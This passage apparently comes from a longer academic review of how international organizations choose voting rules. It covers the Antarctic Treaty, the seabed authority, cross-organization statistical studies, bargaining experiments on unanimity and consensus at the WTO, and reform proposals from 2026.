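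The majority has less power under the treaty than this suggests, because each consultative party can veto an amendment. The consultative parties are the original signatories and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica. Under Article XII, they can amend the treaty at any time by unanimous agreement. Once the treaty has been in force for thirty years, any consultative party can also call a review conference. The conference can approve an amendment by a majority of the parties present, as long as this includes a majority of the consultative parties. But the amendment takes effect only when every consultative party has ratified it.

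After thirty years, a state that uses that veto risks driving other parties out of the treaty. If an amendment approved by the conference has not taken effect within two years, any party may give notice that it will leave, and its withdrawal takes effect two years later. Suppose a state values the existing treaty at 4, the amended treaty at 2 and a collapse of the treaty at 0. During the first thirty years, it blocks the amendment and keeps 4. Afterwards, it would do better to accept the amendment if it expected the majority to leave and the treaty to collapse. The threat to leave works only if the majority would rather have no treaty than the existing one, which is doubtful for a treaty that keeps territorial disputes quiet.

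No party called a review conference when the thirty years ended in June 1991. That October, the consultative parties signed a protocol that banned mining and had a similar amendment procedure. From 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, any consultative party will be able to call a review conference. Even then, an amendment will need ratification by every state that was a consultative party when the protocol was adopted.

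The case therefore supports only half of the story about V3. States insisted on unanimity when they knew little about the continent, but they still kept it after three decades of experience. They may still have been uncertain about the value of Antarctic minerals. Territorial claims are another possible explanation, because a state that claims part of the continent would want to block changes however much it knew about its resources.

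### The seabed and its chambers

The deep ocean floor holds nodules rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. During the 1970s, states negotiated at a UN conference over who could mine them outside national waters and who would receive the income. A few industrial countries had the capital and technology to mine, but developing countries had most of the votes at the conference. In 1982 the conference adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which created an International Seabed Authority to control the mining.

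A council of 36 states held much of the Authority's power. Half of the seats went to groups with particular interests, such as large consumers of the minerals and large investors in mining, and the other half were distributed by geography. The council decided less sensitive matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, which 13 states could block if every member voted, and more sensitive ones by three quarters, which 10 could block. Mining regulations and a few other matters required consensus.

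In January 1982 the Reagan administration demanded that each member state's role in decisions reflect its interests and financial contributions. It also objected that a later review conference could change the mining system for every party once three quarters of them had ratified the change, which could have bound the United States to an amendment its Senate had never approved. It opposed limits on production and the compulsory transfer of mining technology, among other provisions. The convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with the United States voting against. West Germany and Britain abstained, and neither signed it.

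A large majority had adopted an institution without several of the states best able to pay for it or mine the seabed. Almost all of the ratifications came from developing countries as the convention approached the sixty it needed to take effect. Negotiations at the UN produced a second agreement in 1994, which changed the mining provisions before they came into operation.

The 1994 agreement made consensus the general aim and divided the council into chambers for votes on matters of substance. Consumers, investors and exporters of the minerals each have a chamber of four states, and developing countries elected to the remaining seats form another. A decision needs two thirds of the votes, and a majority in any one chamber can block it. Three consumers or three investors can therefore stop a decision that the other 33 members support. The matters that required consensus in 1982 still require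 it.

The agreement offered further protection to states with money at stake:

- The five largest contributors have seats on a finance committee that decides matters of substance by consensus, until the Authority can pay its own way.
- If the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. Two supporters in a chamber of four are enough to save the plan.
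- The review conference lost its power to impose changes on states that had not accepted them.

The consumers' chamber also reserves a seat for the state that had the largest economy when the convention took effect in November 1994 (the United States), if that state wants it.

The redesign fits V2, because states with capital, technology and large markets gained blocking power they had lacked in 1982. Germany joined in 1994, Japan in 1996 and Britain in 1997. But the new voting rules may not have been why they joined, because the same agreement also removed the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology. In addition, the Cold War had ended, many developing countries had become more favourable to markets, and commercial mining looked much further away than it had in the 1970s. All of these changes happened before the industrial states joined, and any of them could have made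 the institution acceptable.

The United States signed the 1994 agreement but never ratified it or the convention. Presidents of both parties supported joining, but a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. In 2012, 34 senators announced their opposition, exactly enough to block ratification. Other governments had negotiated a voting rule that satisfied an American administration, but the Senate's two-thirds requirement kept the country out. Koremenos and colleagues treat domestic politics as an addition to their framework, not part of it, so their conjectures would not have predicted this outcome.

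The United States could also do without the Authority more easily than most states could. A 1980 law allows it to license its own companies to mine the deep seabed, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under that law. This outside option makes membership less valuable to the United States, although a company may find it harder to attract investors if most other states reject its title to the minerals.

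### Buying participation with voting rules

Voting rules helped bring states into these institutions, but the states wanted different things from the rules. In the payments union, the United States wanted a board that could act over European objections, while the European governments wanted the power to block the board's decisions. They could compromise because the union had two levels of decision-making. In aviation, the United States accepted jointly agreed fares because Britain feared American dominance. The industrial states that stayed out of the seabed regime wanted to stop a majority from imposing costs on them.

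It is hard to make concessions on voting conditional on a state's joining. Members of the Seabed Authority changed their treaty to satisfy industrial states, and those changes apply whether or not the United States ratifies. The changes may still have been worth making, since they probably helped to bring in Germany, Japan and Britain. But founders who want a particular state to join could make its voting privileges begin only when it ratifies, or make the treaty's entry into force depend on its ratification. The second option would let that state prevent the institution from coming into existence.

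A veto also harms the other members more in some institutions than in others, depending on whether they can go ahead without the state that refuses. In aviation, two governments could open a route while everyone else disagreed. In the early European payments system, a refusal stopped debts from being cancelled across a whole chain of countries. Offering a reluctant state a veto therefore does the least harm where its refusal affects mainly itself.

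### What a few cases can establish

Negotiating records can reveal why governments chose a voting rule when the treaty does not. The archives that Oatley used show that creditors and debtors resisted the same majority rule because each feared losing control. Someone who knew only that the payments union had vetoes could have attributed them to national pride or to the habits of the OEEC. One well-documented case can therefore show that the reasoning behind V3 influenced governments at least once.

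It cannot show how often this happens. The cases here are also unusual because each negotiation produced an institution. Where states failed to agree on a voting rule, there may be no treaty to study. If great uncertainty often makes states abandon negotiations instead of adopting vetoes, studying only successful negotiations will make V3 look more reliable than it is.

Comparing negotiations over time removes some of these difficulties. The seabed negotiations of 1982 and 1994 concerned the same resource and many of the same states, so differences in geography or technology between two separate organizations cannot explain the new rules. But the voting rules, the mining terms and the political climate changed together. To separate their effects, researchers would need a case in which only the voting rule changed, or enough organizations to compare ones that are similar in all but one respect.

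## Statistical studies of voting rules across organizations

Most studies of voting rules used to cover only a few prominent organizations. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, recorded the original voting rules of 266 organizations that states created between 1944 and 2005. They sought the rules of 334 but could not find clear information on the other 68. The missing organizations were less likely to deal with economics or to have a major power among their founders, so the data somewhat overrepresent organizations with either feature.

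Most of the organizations started out much smaller than the UN or the WTO. Half had fewer than ten founding members, and 29 percent had between three and five.

### One rule for each organization

Blake and Payton sort voting rules into unanimity, majority voting and weighted voting. Majority voting includes two-thirds and other qualified majorities, and weighted voting covers every system with unequal votes, whatever the threshold. About 45 percent of the organizations use majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting, according to Forethought. Nine treaties left the choice of rule for later. New organizations have adopted weighted voting less often since the late 1970s.

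For each organization, the data contain only the rule its highest body uses for ordinary decisions of substance. This makes very different organizations comparable but hides variation within each one. The EU, for instance, gets a single code, although its governments decide foreign policy by unanimity and most laws by qualified majority. A single code probably captures least in ambitious organizations. *With Great Power Comes Great Dispersion*, by Rodríguez Alcázar, Jetschke and colleagues, links the competences of regional organizations to how widely they disperse power.

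### Four aims in tension

Blake and Payton argue that states want four things from a voting rule, though no rule does well on all four. These are control over decisions, the membership of the states the organization needs, compliance with its decisions, and responsiveness, the ability to act quickly when circumstances change.

| Rule | Control | Membership | Compliance | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
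| Unanimity | high for every state | attractive to all | high | low |
| Majority | low for any single state | deters states that expect to be outvoted | uncertain | high |
| Weighted | high for states with many votes | attracts important states | lowest | depends on whether the largest members agree |

Compliance is high under unanimity because a state can block any decision it does not intend to follow. Compliance may fall if a state later changes its mind about a decision and the others veto any revision. Blake and Payton expect this to be uncommon because the state can threaten to block new proposals, and because many decisions expire or come up for review.

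The International Bauxite Association shows that founders can value attracting members over an organization's responsiveness. Australia, the only developed country among the founders, objected to majority voting, under which the developing countries could have outvoted it. The other founders accepted unanimity to make sure Australia joined.

Compliance is hardest to secure under weighted voting because states with few votes can rarely influence a decision they dislike. States with many votes can often secure it anyway by paying or threatening the others. In a commodity organization, a leading producer can change its own output to move the world price and punish members that exceed their quotas.

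### What predicts the rule

If this account is right, states should choose unanimity where control matters most, weighted voting where they need particular members, and majority voting where an organization has so many members that vetoes would paralyse it. Blake and Payton tested these predictions with a regression, a method for estimating how the probability of each rule changes with one feature of an organization while the others stay the same.

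| Feature of the organization | Estimated change in probability |
|---|---|
| Bank or fund | weighted voting, up 76 percentage points |
| Commodity organization | weighted voting, up 30 points |
| Major power among the founders | weighted voting, up 8 points |
| Security organization | unanimity, up 48 points |
| Other economic organization | unanimity, up 36 points |

These estimates start from an organization with none of the listed features and about 15 founders, the average number. Such an organization has roughly a 25 percent chance of using unanimity and only a few percent chance of using weighted voting. A security organization of the same size therefore has about a 73 percent chance of using unanimity, and a bank of that size has about an 80 percent chance of using weighted voting.

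Unanimity also becomes less likely as the number of founders grows. For an organization with none of the listed features, the probability of unanimity is about 50 percent with five founders, 25 percent with 15, and close to zero with more than 40. Above 40 founders, the probability of majority voting exceeds 90 percent.

These results support V1, the conjecture that individual control falls as membership grows. They also fit V2, which links unequal control to unequal contributions, though Blake and Payton did not measure contributions. Instead, they assumed, plausibly, that banks and commodity organizations depend on a few members, and they used the presence of a major power as another sign of such dependence. The major power estimate tests V2 more generally because it applies to organizations of every kind, but it is by far the smallest of the five estimates.

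The security estimate is less informative about V3, the conjecture that uncertainty leads states to keep more power to block. Blake and Payton expected unanimity in security and economics because those fields affect governments' core interests. High stakes make an unforeseen decision more harmful, so the result is consistent with V3. But Maggi and Morelli's model also predicts unanimity when decisions are too important for outvoted states to obey, even if every state knows the consequences. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare security organizations that faced different levels of uncertainty.

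V1 and V3 imply opposite voting rules for a large security organization. A rough calculation from the published probabilities suggests that a security organization with 25 founders is about equally likely to choose unanimity or majority voting, and that one with 40 founders has only about a 15 percent chance of choosing unanimity. This is an extrapolation, because few security organizations are that large. Two with dozens of members, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports, are both listed in the data under unanimity.

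### Consensus as an addition to voting

Blake and Payton also found that unanimity became more common over time relative to majority voting. But they count consensus as a form of unanimity, so the trend could reflect either a return to strict vetoes or a move to a looser procedure. In *What Consensus?*, Gould (2016) separated consensus from strict unanimity in data on 219 organizations and found that the use of consensus had grown while the use of strict unanimity had levelled off. By 2012, consensus was the main rule in 27 percent of the organizations founded between 1945 and 1989 and in 60 percent of those founded later.

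International organizations use "consensus" for quite different rules. In the Organization of the Black Sea Economic Cooperation, one objection prevents consensus. At the International Renewable Energy Agency, a decision can count as consensus even if two members object. At the IMF, the chair looks for a position that could win a weighted vote. Gould concludes that these procedures share only the absence of a public vote. A dataset that counts all of them as unanimity therefore exaggerates how often a single state can block a decision.

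Many organizations combine consensus with a formal voting rule. Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, argues that the demand for this combination comes from whichever states expect to lose a vote. These are usually the small states where votes are weighted, but where votes are equal they can be the major powers, which lost their majorities in many organizations as colonies became independent. In the negotiations on the law of the sea, for example, the industrial states refused to negotiate under majority rule, and the conference agreed in 1974 to vote on substantive matters only after exhausting all efforts at consensus.

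Payton found 18 organizations whose written rules provide for both consensus and voting. Half have weighted votes and half have equal ones, which fits the argument that either group may want consensus. At least one major power helped found 78 percent of them, compared with 59 percent of the organizations with a voting rule but no consensus procedure. With so few cases, a difference this large could arise by chance (p = 0.12). The comparison also doesn't show who asked for the procedure, so the evidence for the argument comes mostly from individual negotiations.

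Gould tested six explanations for the spread of consensus. Five of them failed:

- Powerful states might prefer consensus because it lets them apply pressure informally, but organizations that include the United States were no more likely to use it.
- Consensus might be more practical in small organizations, but those with more founders tended to use it more.
- Regional organizations might find agreement easier, but they did not differ from the rest.
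- European states might share a norm of seeking consensus, but Western European organizations used it less than others.
- Organizations that depend on a few contributors might use it to give those states more control, but banks and funds used it less.

Gould rates the founders' average level of democracy on a scale from −1 to 1. If the average rises from −0.1 to 0.9, the estimated probability of consensus rises from 39 to 62 percent. Gould's preferred explanation is secrecy. Democratic leaders have to answer to voters for what they concede abroad, and consensus makes it harder to tell what they agreed to because there is no public vote.

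This evidence is weaker than it looks. The estimate comes from a model that leaves out whether an organization is a bank. When that variable is included, the estimated effect of democracy falls by about a fifth and is significant only at the 10 percent level. Gould drops the variable because it is a poor test of V2, but it may still be needed to compare similar organizations. Gould also matches the founders' level of democracy to the rules in force in 2012, although some older organizations adopted consensus long after their founding. The data do not measure secrecy itself, so democracies could prefer consensus for some other reason.

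Gould's findings on size complicate the support for V1. None of the organizations with more than 61 members uses strict unanimity, as V1 predicts, but consensus becomes more likely as the number of founders grows, though this result also loses significance once the model includes banks. Where a treaty allows a vote when consensus fails, members of large organizations have formally given up their individual vetoes, but they keep them in practice if they never hold that vote, as at the WTO.

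### Exit clauses where states can be outvoted

States that give up a veto may want another form of protection. Daßler and colleagues tested this by extending Blake and Payton's data to 2014 and adding information on exit clauses.

| | Unanimity | Majority | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit clause | 39 | 70 | 37 |
| No exit clause | 55 | 52 | 11 |
| Share with an exit clause | 41% | 57% | 77% |

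The founders' differences in power, their voting records at the UN, the size of the organization and its field could affect both the voting rule and whether there is an exit clause. With these held constant, the estimated probability of an exit clause is about 40 percent under unanimity and almost 70 percent under other rules. Compared with unanimity, the probability is 26 percentage points higher under majority voting and 34 points higher under weighted voting. This analysis covers 171 of the 264 organizations, because the data on the others were incomplete.

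Exit clauses are also more common when the founders differ more in material power. The estimated probability of an exit clause exceeds 90 percent when power is most unequal and decisions do not require unanimity, and is below 20 percent when power is most equal and decisions do require it. Both results fit the argument that weak states accept being outvoted in return for the right to leave. If states wanted exit clauses only to protect against unforeseen shocks, the clauses should be about equally common under every voting rule.

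However, the data do not show which states asked for the clauses, and strong states may value them too. United Nations University's *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) finds that the states that leave often have preferences far from those of other members and are often losing power relative to them. It describes many withdrawals as last attempts to force a change in the organization. The insurance argument would predict the distant preferences, but a state that is losing power may still be one of the strongest members. Exit clauses probably give such states leverage as well.

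An exit right can also apply only to states that lose a vote. At the International Criminal Court, a member normally has to give a year's notice to withdraw, but one outvoted on an amendment can leave immediately. Withdrawal does not end cases already under way, so a government cannot use it to escape an investigation.

### Shared outlook and type of government

Political scientists use "pooling" for the transfer of authority from individual states to a group that decides by majority. Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and their colleagues studied pooling in 76 organizations and argue that it depends on how far the members share norms and how many policy areas the organization covers, according to Tallberg and Vikberg's *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations* (2025). The importance of shared norms is consistent with Maggi and Morelli's result that majority rule is easier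 to sustain among members who tend to agree. Neither V1 nor V2 takes shared norms into account, so two organizations with the same number of members and the same inequality in contributions could still choose different rules.

Most studies have found little or no difference between democracies and autocracies in their acceptance of majority voting, although many scholars have expected democracies to accept it more readily. Blake and Payton found that the founders' average level of democracy had no significant effect on the voting rule. Tallberg and Vikberg cite Kristina Daugirdas and Tom Ginsburg's study of about 400 founding treaties, which found majority voting about as common in authoritarian organizations as in democratic ones.

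Tallberg and Vikberg argue that the effect of democratic membership on pooling depends on what the organization is for. A general-purpose organization, such as the EU, can take up any problem its members face, so an autocratic government may fear that a majority will eventually extend cooperation to matters that threaten its hold on power. This risk is smaller in a task-specific organization because its job is fixed. They followed 40 organizations from 1950 to 2019 and found that in general-purpose organizations, pooling tended to increase with the share of members that were democracies, but they found no relationship in task-specific ones. A larger sample of 74 organizations gave similar results.

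A narrow mandate therefore seems to make majority voting less threatening to autocracies. This fits the earlier argument that states accept majority rule more easily when they limit what the majority may decide. But a narrow mandate is not enough on its own, because many security organizations also have a specific task and still use unanimity.

### The three conjectures

| Conjecture | Evidence in favour | Reasons for doubt |
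|---|---|---|
| V1: more members, less individual control | Blake and Payton find that unanimity almost disappears above 40 founders | Gould finds more consensus in organizations with more founders |
| V2: unequal contributions, unequal control | Blake and Payton find far more weighted voting in banks and commodity organizations | They do not measure contributions, and the effect of major powers is small |
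| V3: more uncertainty, more power to block | Blake and Payton find far more unanimity in security organizations | The field of an organization reflects its stakes at least as much as its uncertainty |

V1 has the clearest support as a description of written rules. These data still don't test V3 directly, though the exit clause study bears on it indirectly by suggesting that states often replace a veto with another safeguard.

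### Written rules and actual decisions

The UN Charter provides for votes in the General Assembly, but the Assembly adopts about three quarters of its resolutions without one, according to Payton. A dataset of founding treaties does not show this practice. Blake and Payton respond that formal rules affect decisions even when nobody votes, and Malis and colleagues argue much the same for the World Bank and the IMF. At the Inter-American Development Bank, which decides mostly by consensus, sponsors have withdrawn loan proposals that would not have won a vote. This is a good reason to study written rules, but it does not show that they matter equally everywhere. The required majority has little influence if members know that nobody will ever call a vote.

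Gould's data partly address the problem because they describe the rules in 2012, after some organizations had changed theirs, and include secondary rules. But they still come from documents, and evidence on what members actually do exists mainly for single organizations. Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby's *United Nations General Assembly Decision-Making dataset* covers more than 22,000 decisions between 1946 and 2023, including those taken without a vote. Researchers can use such records to trace how practice changed while the voting rule stayed constant. Doing the same for hundreds of organizations would require minutes and decision records that many of them may not publish.

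### Choosing members and rules together

The link between size and majority voting does not establish that having more members causes states to give up their vetoes. Suppose half of all new organizations deal with matters on which governments insist on a veto, so their founders invite only six states to avoid deadlock. The other half deal with routine matters, invite 40 states and vote by majority. Size would then predict the voting rule perfectly, but adding 34 members to a small organization would cause deadlock without persuading any state to give up its veto.

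Blake and Payton's regression controls for an organization's field, which removes part of this problem. But two security organizations can still differ in how sensitive their work is, and the founders know this when they decide whom to invite. Daßler and colleagues face the same problem with voting rules and exit clauses. They treat the two as a joint choice and do not claim that one causes the other.

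Tallberg and Vikberg come closest to a solution by comparing each organization with itself over time, so that lasting differences between organizations cannot explain the results. But they study changes in the share of democracies, not in the number of members. A better test of V1 would use organizations whose membership depends largely on geography, such as commissions for cross-border rivers, because their founders cannot easily leave out a state on the river to make unanimity work.

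### Copied charters

New organizations may also copy the rules of older ones. Over 70 percent of the banks in Gould's data use weighted majority voting. The Inter-American Development Bank gives each member 135 basic votes and adds more in proportion to its capital. The World Bank similarly combines basic votes with votes based on shares. Under V2, the banks have similar rules because they all need large contributors. But the founders of later banks may instead have started from the World Bank's charter.

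Copying would weaken the statistical evidence even if the original choice was rational. Blake and Payton's data include 25 banks and funds, which are 25 separate pieces of evidence that unequal contributions lead to weighted votes only if each group of founders worked out its own rule. If most of them copied one charter, the data contain far fewer independent cases, and the estimate of 76 percentage points is less certain than the regression implies.

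Authoritarian organizations may also copy the designs of democratic ones to appear legitimate, a suggestion Tallberg and Vikberg attribute to Daugirdas and Ginsburg, among others. This could explain why Tallberg and Vikberg's study found so little difference between the two. If so, organizations with similar treaties might make decisions in very different ways.

Daßler and colleagues also consider whether copying explains their results. They think it is unlikely to be the main cause because the details of exit clauses vary so much. This argument is reasonable for exit clauses but weaker for voting rules in banks, which look much more uniform. Researchers could test for copying by comparing the wording of charters and checking whether new organizations follow older ones to which their founders already belong. The most informative cases would be those where the older rule does not suit the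 new problem, such as a fund to which all members contribute equally. V2 predicts equal votes in such a fund, whereas founders who copied the World Bank's formula without adjusting it would leave room for unequal votes if contributions later diverged.

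## Experiments and decision records on deadlock

Organizations that require unanimity often handle the matters on which governments disagree most. If one of them rarely reaches a decision, the cause may be the voting rule, or its members may want such different things that no rule would help. Comparing the number of decisions different organizations make therefore cannot easily separate these causes. Laboratory experiments can separate them on a small scale, because the researcher gives every group the same problem and changes only the rule.

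### Dividing £20

Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013), tested Buchanan and Tullock's claim that people bargain harder when everyone must agree. They put 48 students at Oxford in groups of three to divide £20. Each member wrote a proposal and voted on all three, and a computer then picked one proposal at random and counted its votes. If it failed, the money shrank by 10 percent and the group tried again. Half of the students played under majority rule and half under unanimity. Each student played 15 games with changing partners and received the winnings from one game chosen at random.

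Standard bargaining theory predicts that the first proposal will pass under either rule. If it fails, £18 remains, and each member can expect a third of that, or £6. The proposer therefore needs to offer £6 for each vote, so it should buy one vote and keep £14 under majority rule, or buy two and keep £8 under unanimity.

In the experiment, 87 percent of first proposals passed under majority rule, compared with 70 percent under unanimity. If later proposals failed at the same rates, delay would cost a group about 30 pence of its £20 under majority rule and about 80 pence under unanimity. The average student would be less than 20 pence worse off under unanimity.

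The rules differed more in how they treated the student who got the least. In the last ten games under majority rule, over three quarters of proposals gave one student nothing. Under unanimity, nearly every proposal gave each student at least 30 percent. A student who disliked risk could reasonably have preferred unanimity despite the delays, just as risk-averse states value a veto in rational design theory.

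Individual students also seemed to bargain harder under unanimity. They rejected 64 percent of offers that matched what they could expect from another round, compared with 48 percent under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that refusing an offer is riskier under majority rule because the next proposer may leave out the student who refused.

Their next experiment gave less support to this explanation. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), Miller and Vanberg put 101 students in groups of three or seven and halved the money after each failed round. The groups of three again divided £20, and the groups of seven divided £50.

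| Group | Lost after each failed round | First proposals passed, majority | First proposals passed, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three students (2013) | 10% | 87% | 70% |
| Three students (2014) | 50% | 88% | 74% |
| Seven students (2014) | 50% | 75% | 67% |

Proposals again failed more often under unanimity, although the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level once the analysis allows for similarities among students in the same session. The extra failures came mostly from the number of votes required. Students facing similar offers were no more likely to reject them under unanimity, and in groups of seven they were less likely to. The other members in those groups voted for proposals 91 percent of the time under unanimity, but if six people each accept that often, independently of one another, all six will accept only 57 percent of the time.

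Buchanan and Tullock also expected agreement to become relatively harder to reach under unanimity as groups grow. In the experiment, larger groups failed more often under both rules, but the gap between the rules did not widen and, if anything, narrowed. This is some evidence against the idea that size alone makes vetoes unworkable, but a group of seven students is far smaller than most global organizations.

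The two earlier experiments let students bargain only through proposals and votes. *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* let participants talk before each proposal, but every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end without a deal. Groups talked longer when they needed unanimity. *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025) let groups choose their own voting rule. They tended to choose less demanding rules when reaching a decision was costly and being outvoted did little harm, as Buchanan and Tullock predicted.

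Giving only one member a veto also causes delay. Miller and Vanberg describe an experiment by John Kagel and colleagues in which one member of each three-person group could block any proposal. That member received a larger share, and the groups took longer to agree than groups where nobody had a veto.

### When waiting is worthwhile

In these experiments, delay always wastes money. In real negotiations, members may gain more from an agreement if they wait, for instance because they learn how to design a better one. Majority rule can then produce a deal too early.

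Suppose three states can share 10 now or 12 next year, and each expects an equal third, 4, if they wait. Under majority rule, a proposer can offer one partner 4 today and keep 6. The two approve the split, the third state gets nothing, and the group loses the 2 it would have gained by waiting. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to give 4 to each of the others and would keep only 2, so it waits.

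*Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) extends this theory to people who dislike risk. When the gain can change over time, members do at least as well under unanimity as under majority rule, even though they delay in more cases. An organization that decides slowly is therefore not necessarily in deadlock. To tell, one would need to know whether its members were losing anything by waiting.

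### Committing in advance to refuse

Standard theory does not explain why negotiators who know one another's interests would delay agreement. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, explain it with the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to compromise. For example, a negotiator can announce a demand so publicly that backing down would be humiliating, or send a delegate who has no authority to accept less.

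In their model, every member begins each round by declaring the smallest share it will accept. Each declaration binds with a fixed probability and otherwise fails. One might fail, for instance, if a government bases its position in climate talks on its emissions per person and then loses the argument because new data show that they are higher than it thought. A randomly chosen member then makes a proposal and is not bound by its own declaration.

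Suppose three states are dividing a gain of 100 that shrinks by 10 percent after each failed round, and each state's commitments hold 80 percent of the time. In one equilibrium, each state commits to refusing anything below about 49. If both of the other states' commitments hold, meeting their demands leaves the proposer with only 2, so it waits for another round, which is worth about 25 to it. The states can agree only if at least one of those two commitments fails, which happens 36 percent of the time. On average, they therefore need almost three rounds and lose about 15 percent of the gain. No state can do better by asking for less, because it would then receive no more than it could get by waiting.

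In another equilibrium, each state demands only 35 and they agree at once. With three states, this equilibrium exists only if commitments hold at least half the time. If commitments fail often, a state does better to demand more, in the hope that another state's commitment will fail and free up money. In a larger group, somebody's commitment is more likely to fail, so the temptation to demand more is stronger. Immediate agreement is possible among ten members only if commitments hold at least about 92 percent of the time, and among thirty only if they hold at least about 98 percent of the time.

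Under majority rule, a state that commits to a high demand gets nothing, because the proposer can turn to a state that demands less. States therefore undercut one another until no demand is high enough to delay agreement. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that this happens under every rule short of unanimity, even one that requires all votes but one. The published version of their paper, *Commitment and conflict in unanimity bargaining* (2025), therefore calls unanimity "uniquely inefficient".

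This result would be useful for treaty negotiators, since many governments might give up an individual veto if any two of them could still block a decision together. But it depends on the members being interchangeable. If an agreement is worthless without one particular state, the others still need that state's participation even if they can outvote it. The model also deliberately leaves out the harm a majority could do to the member it excludes. And two states that want the same thing can commit together, which would restore the problem under an all-but-one rule.

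Miettinen and Vanberg find that unanimity is most harmful in large groups that meet rarely. When rounds are close together, commitments have little time to fail between them, and immediate agreement becomes possible again. Climate negotiators, whose main conference meets once a year, are in a worse position than an executive board that meets every week.

People may also use commitments less than the model assumes. In Chlass and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), participants in two-party bargaining experiments could commit in advance to rejecting low offers. They did so, but less aggressively than theory predicts. Diplomats have more practice and more to gain than the participants, so this is weak evidence that governments would show similar restraint.

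### Keeping a veto but counting a majority

States that insist on a veto can have one without requiring unanimity. Bouton and colleagues propose combining majority rule with a separate right of veto, so that members can express doubts without blocking a decision.

Suppose five states want a reform only if it is safe, and each has a private assessment that is right 70 percent of the time. If each votes according to its own assessment, a safe reform passes 17 percent of the time under unanimity and 84 percent under majority rule. An unsafe reform passes less than 1 percent of the time under unanimity, where any state that knows it is unsafe can veto it, and 16 percent under majority rule. States may instead vote strategically. Under unanimity, a state with mild doubts might vote yes because it expects any state with serious doubts to vote no.

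Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe prove in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (2018) that majority rule with a veto can leave every member better off than the usual forms of unanimity. They also ran laboratory experiments on a related rule, unanimity with constructive abstention, which lets members withhold support without blocking a decision. In a 2015 World Economic Forum article, they reported strong support for the conclusion that this rule works better than unanimity without abstention.

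A separate veto would help founders less if they mainly expect disputes over who gets what than if they expect honest disagreement about risks, because members can still use it to extract concessions.

### Why WTO members do not vote

WTO members could break many of their deadlocks by using their right to vote. Wolfe and Ungphakorn (2025), in *On the Rocks*, count only one vote, on Ecuador's admission in 1995, and members soon regarded it as a mistake because they already had a consensus. In 1999 members could not agree on a new director-general, but they still refused to vote because they feared that votes on larger matters would follow.

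Wolfe and Ungphakorn argue that voting on trade obligations could destroy the WTO because governments would ignore votes they lost. If outvoted, neither the United States nor India would give up its farm subsidies. American law has also, since 1994, included the objective that the WTO continue to decide by consensus. Opponents of a vote could even block it by refusing to approve the meeting's agenda.

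This is the enforcement problem that Maggi and Morelli describe. A vote that exposed members' unwillingness to obey could also weaken rules they already follow.

### Reverse consensus and the missing judges

The WTO's founders removed the veto from one important decision, the adoption of dispute rulings. Under the GATT, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. Under the WTO's rule of reverse consensus, a ruling stands unless all members, including the government that won, agree to reject it, so adoption is practically automatic.

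But members still appoint the judges of the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, by ordinary consensus. The United States objected to how the court was using its powers and began blocking appointments under President Obama. The court lost its quorum in December 2019, and its last judge left in November 2020. In April 2025, 130 members proposed filling the vacancies for the 86th time, and the United States blocked the proposal again, according to Van den Bossche.

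The vacancies gave losing governments a new way to escape rulings. The WTO cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can appeal to a court without judges and leave the case unresolved. The United States and some other members have done this. One member's veto over appointments has therefore defeated a rule designed to stop a single member from blocking rulings. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but this does not bind the rest.

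The United States also used a veto over procedure against Venezuela, which had a right to a panel to examine American trade restrictions. The United States blocked the agenda of the meeting that was due to set up the panel. An organization can have a majoritarian rule for its main decisions and still give each member a veto through its agenda or its appointments.

Voting on appointments would probably have kept the court open, but it would not have ended the American objections, and the United States could still have refused to comply with the court's rulings. The consensus rule allowed the United States to close the court alone, which it wanted to do because of the dispute over the court's powers.

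### Disagreement under the same rule

Consensus alone does not seem to cause deadlock at the WTO. The committees that oversee existing agreements work fairly well under consensus, according to Wolfe and Ungphakorn. The Uruguay Round of 1986–94, which created the WTO, also succeeded under consensus. Governments could trade concessions across subjects, for instance by accepting rules on intellectual property in return for lower barriers to textiles. The next large round, launched in 2001, offered similar trades but failed.

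The effect of the rule is easier to see where the same governments opposed two agreements but could block only one. In 2021, a group of WTO members, now about 70, agreed on rules for regulating services. They could add these rules to their own lists of commitments without the whole organization's consent. India and South Africa objected and delayed the process but could not stop it. The investment agreement that India kept out of the WTO's treaties at the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé did not fit into those lists and needed consensus. India had blocked it since 2024, at times with support from South Africa and Türkiye.

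The comparison is imperfect because India also argues that investment does not belong in a trade organization, but it suggests that the consensus requirement had its own effect. The 129 supporters of the investment agreement make up 78 percent of the WTO's members, enough to approve it even if a three-fourths majority were required.

A government may also block an agreement it has no objection to. In 2014, India held up an agreement on customs procedures whose contents it accepted, because it wanted better terms for its public food stocks. The other members gave it some of what it wanted. Ten years later, India blocked a plan for further agricultural talks, again over its food stocks, but got nothing. Both times, India used its veto much as states do in Miettinen and Vanberg's model, refusing a deal to improve its share. It would therefore be a mistake to count these deadlocks as disagreements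 over customs or the agricultural plan.

### The 2026 reform dispute

Every government that submitted a reform proposal before or after the Yaoundé conference said that it wanted to keep consensus, according to Naidu, who works for the South Centre, an organization of developing countries. They disagreed about what that meant. Several of the proposals would make it harder for one member to block:

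- Australia would let any formal objection stop a fundamental decision, but procedural decisions would fail only if an important part of the interests concerned kept up its opposition.
- Switzerland suggested an understanding that members will not block decisions that impose no obligations on them and do not affect their interests.
- Argentina would let an agreement among some members join the WTO's treaties once it had enough support. An objector would have to show in writing that a vital national interest was at stake.
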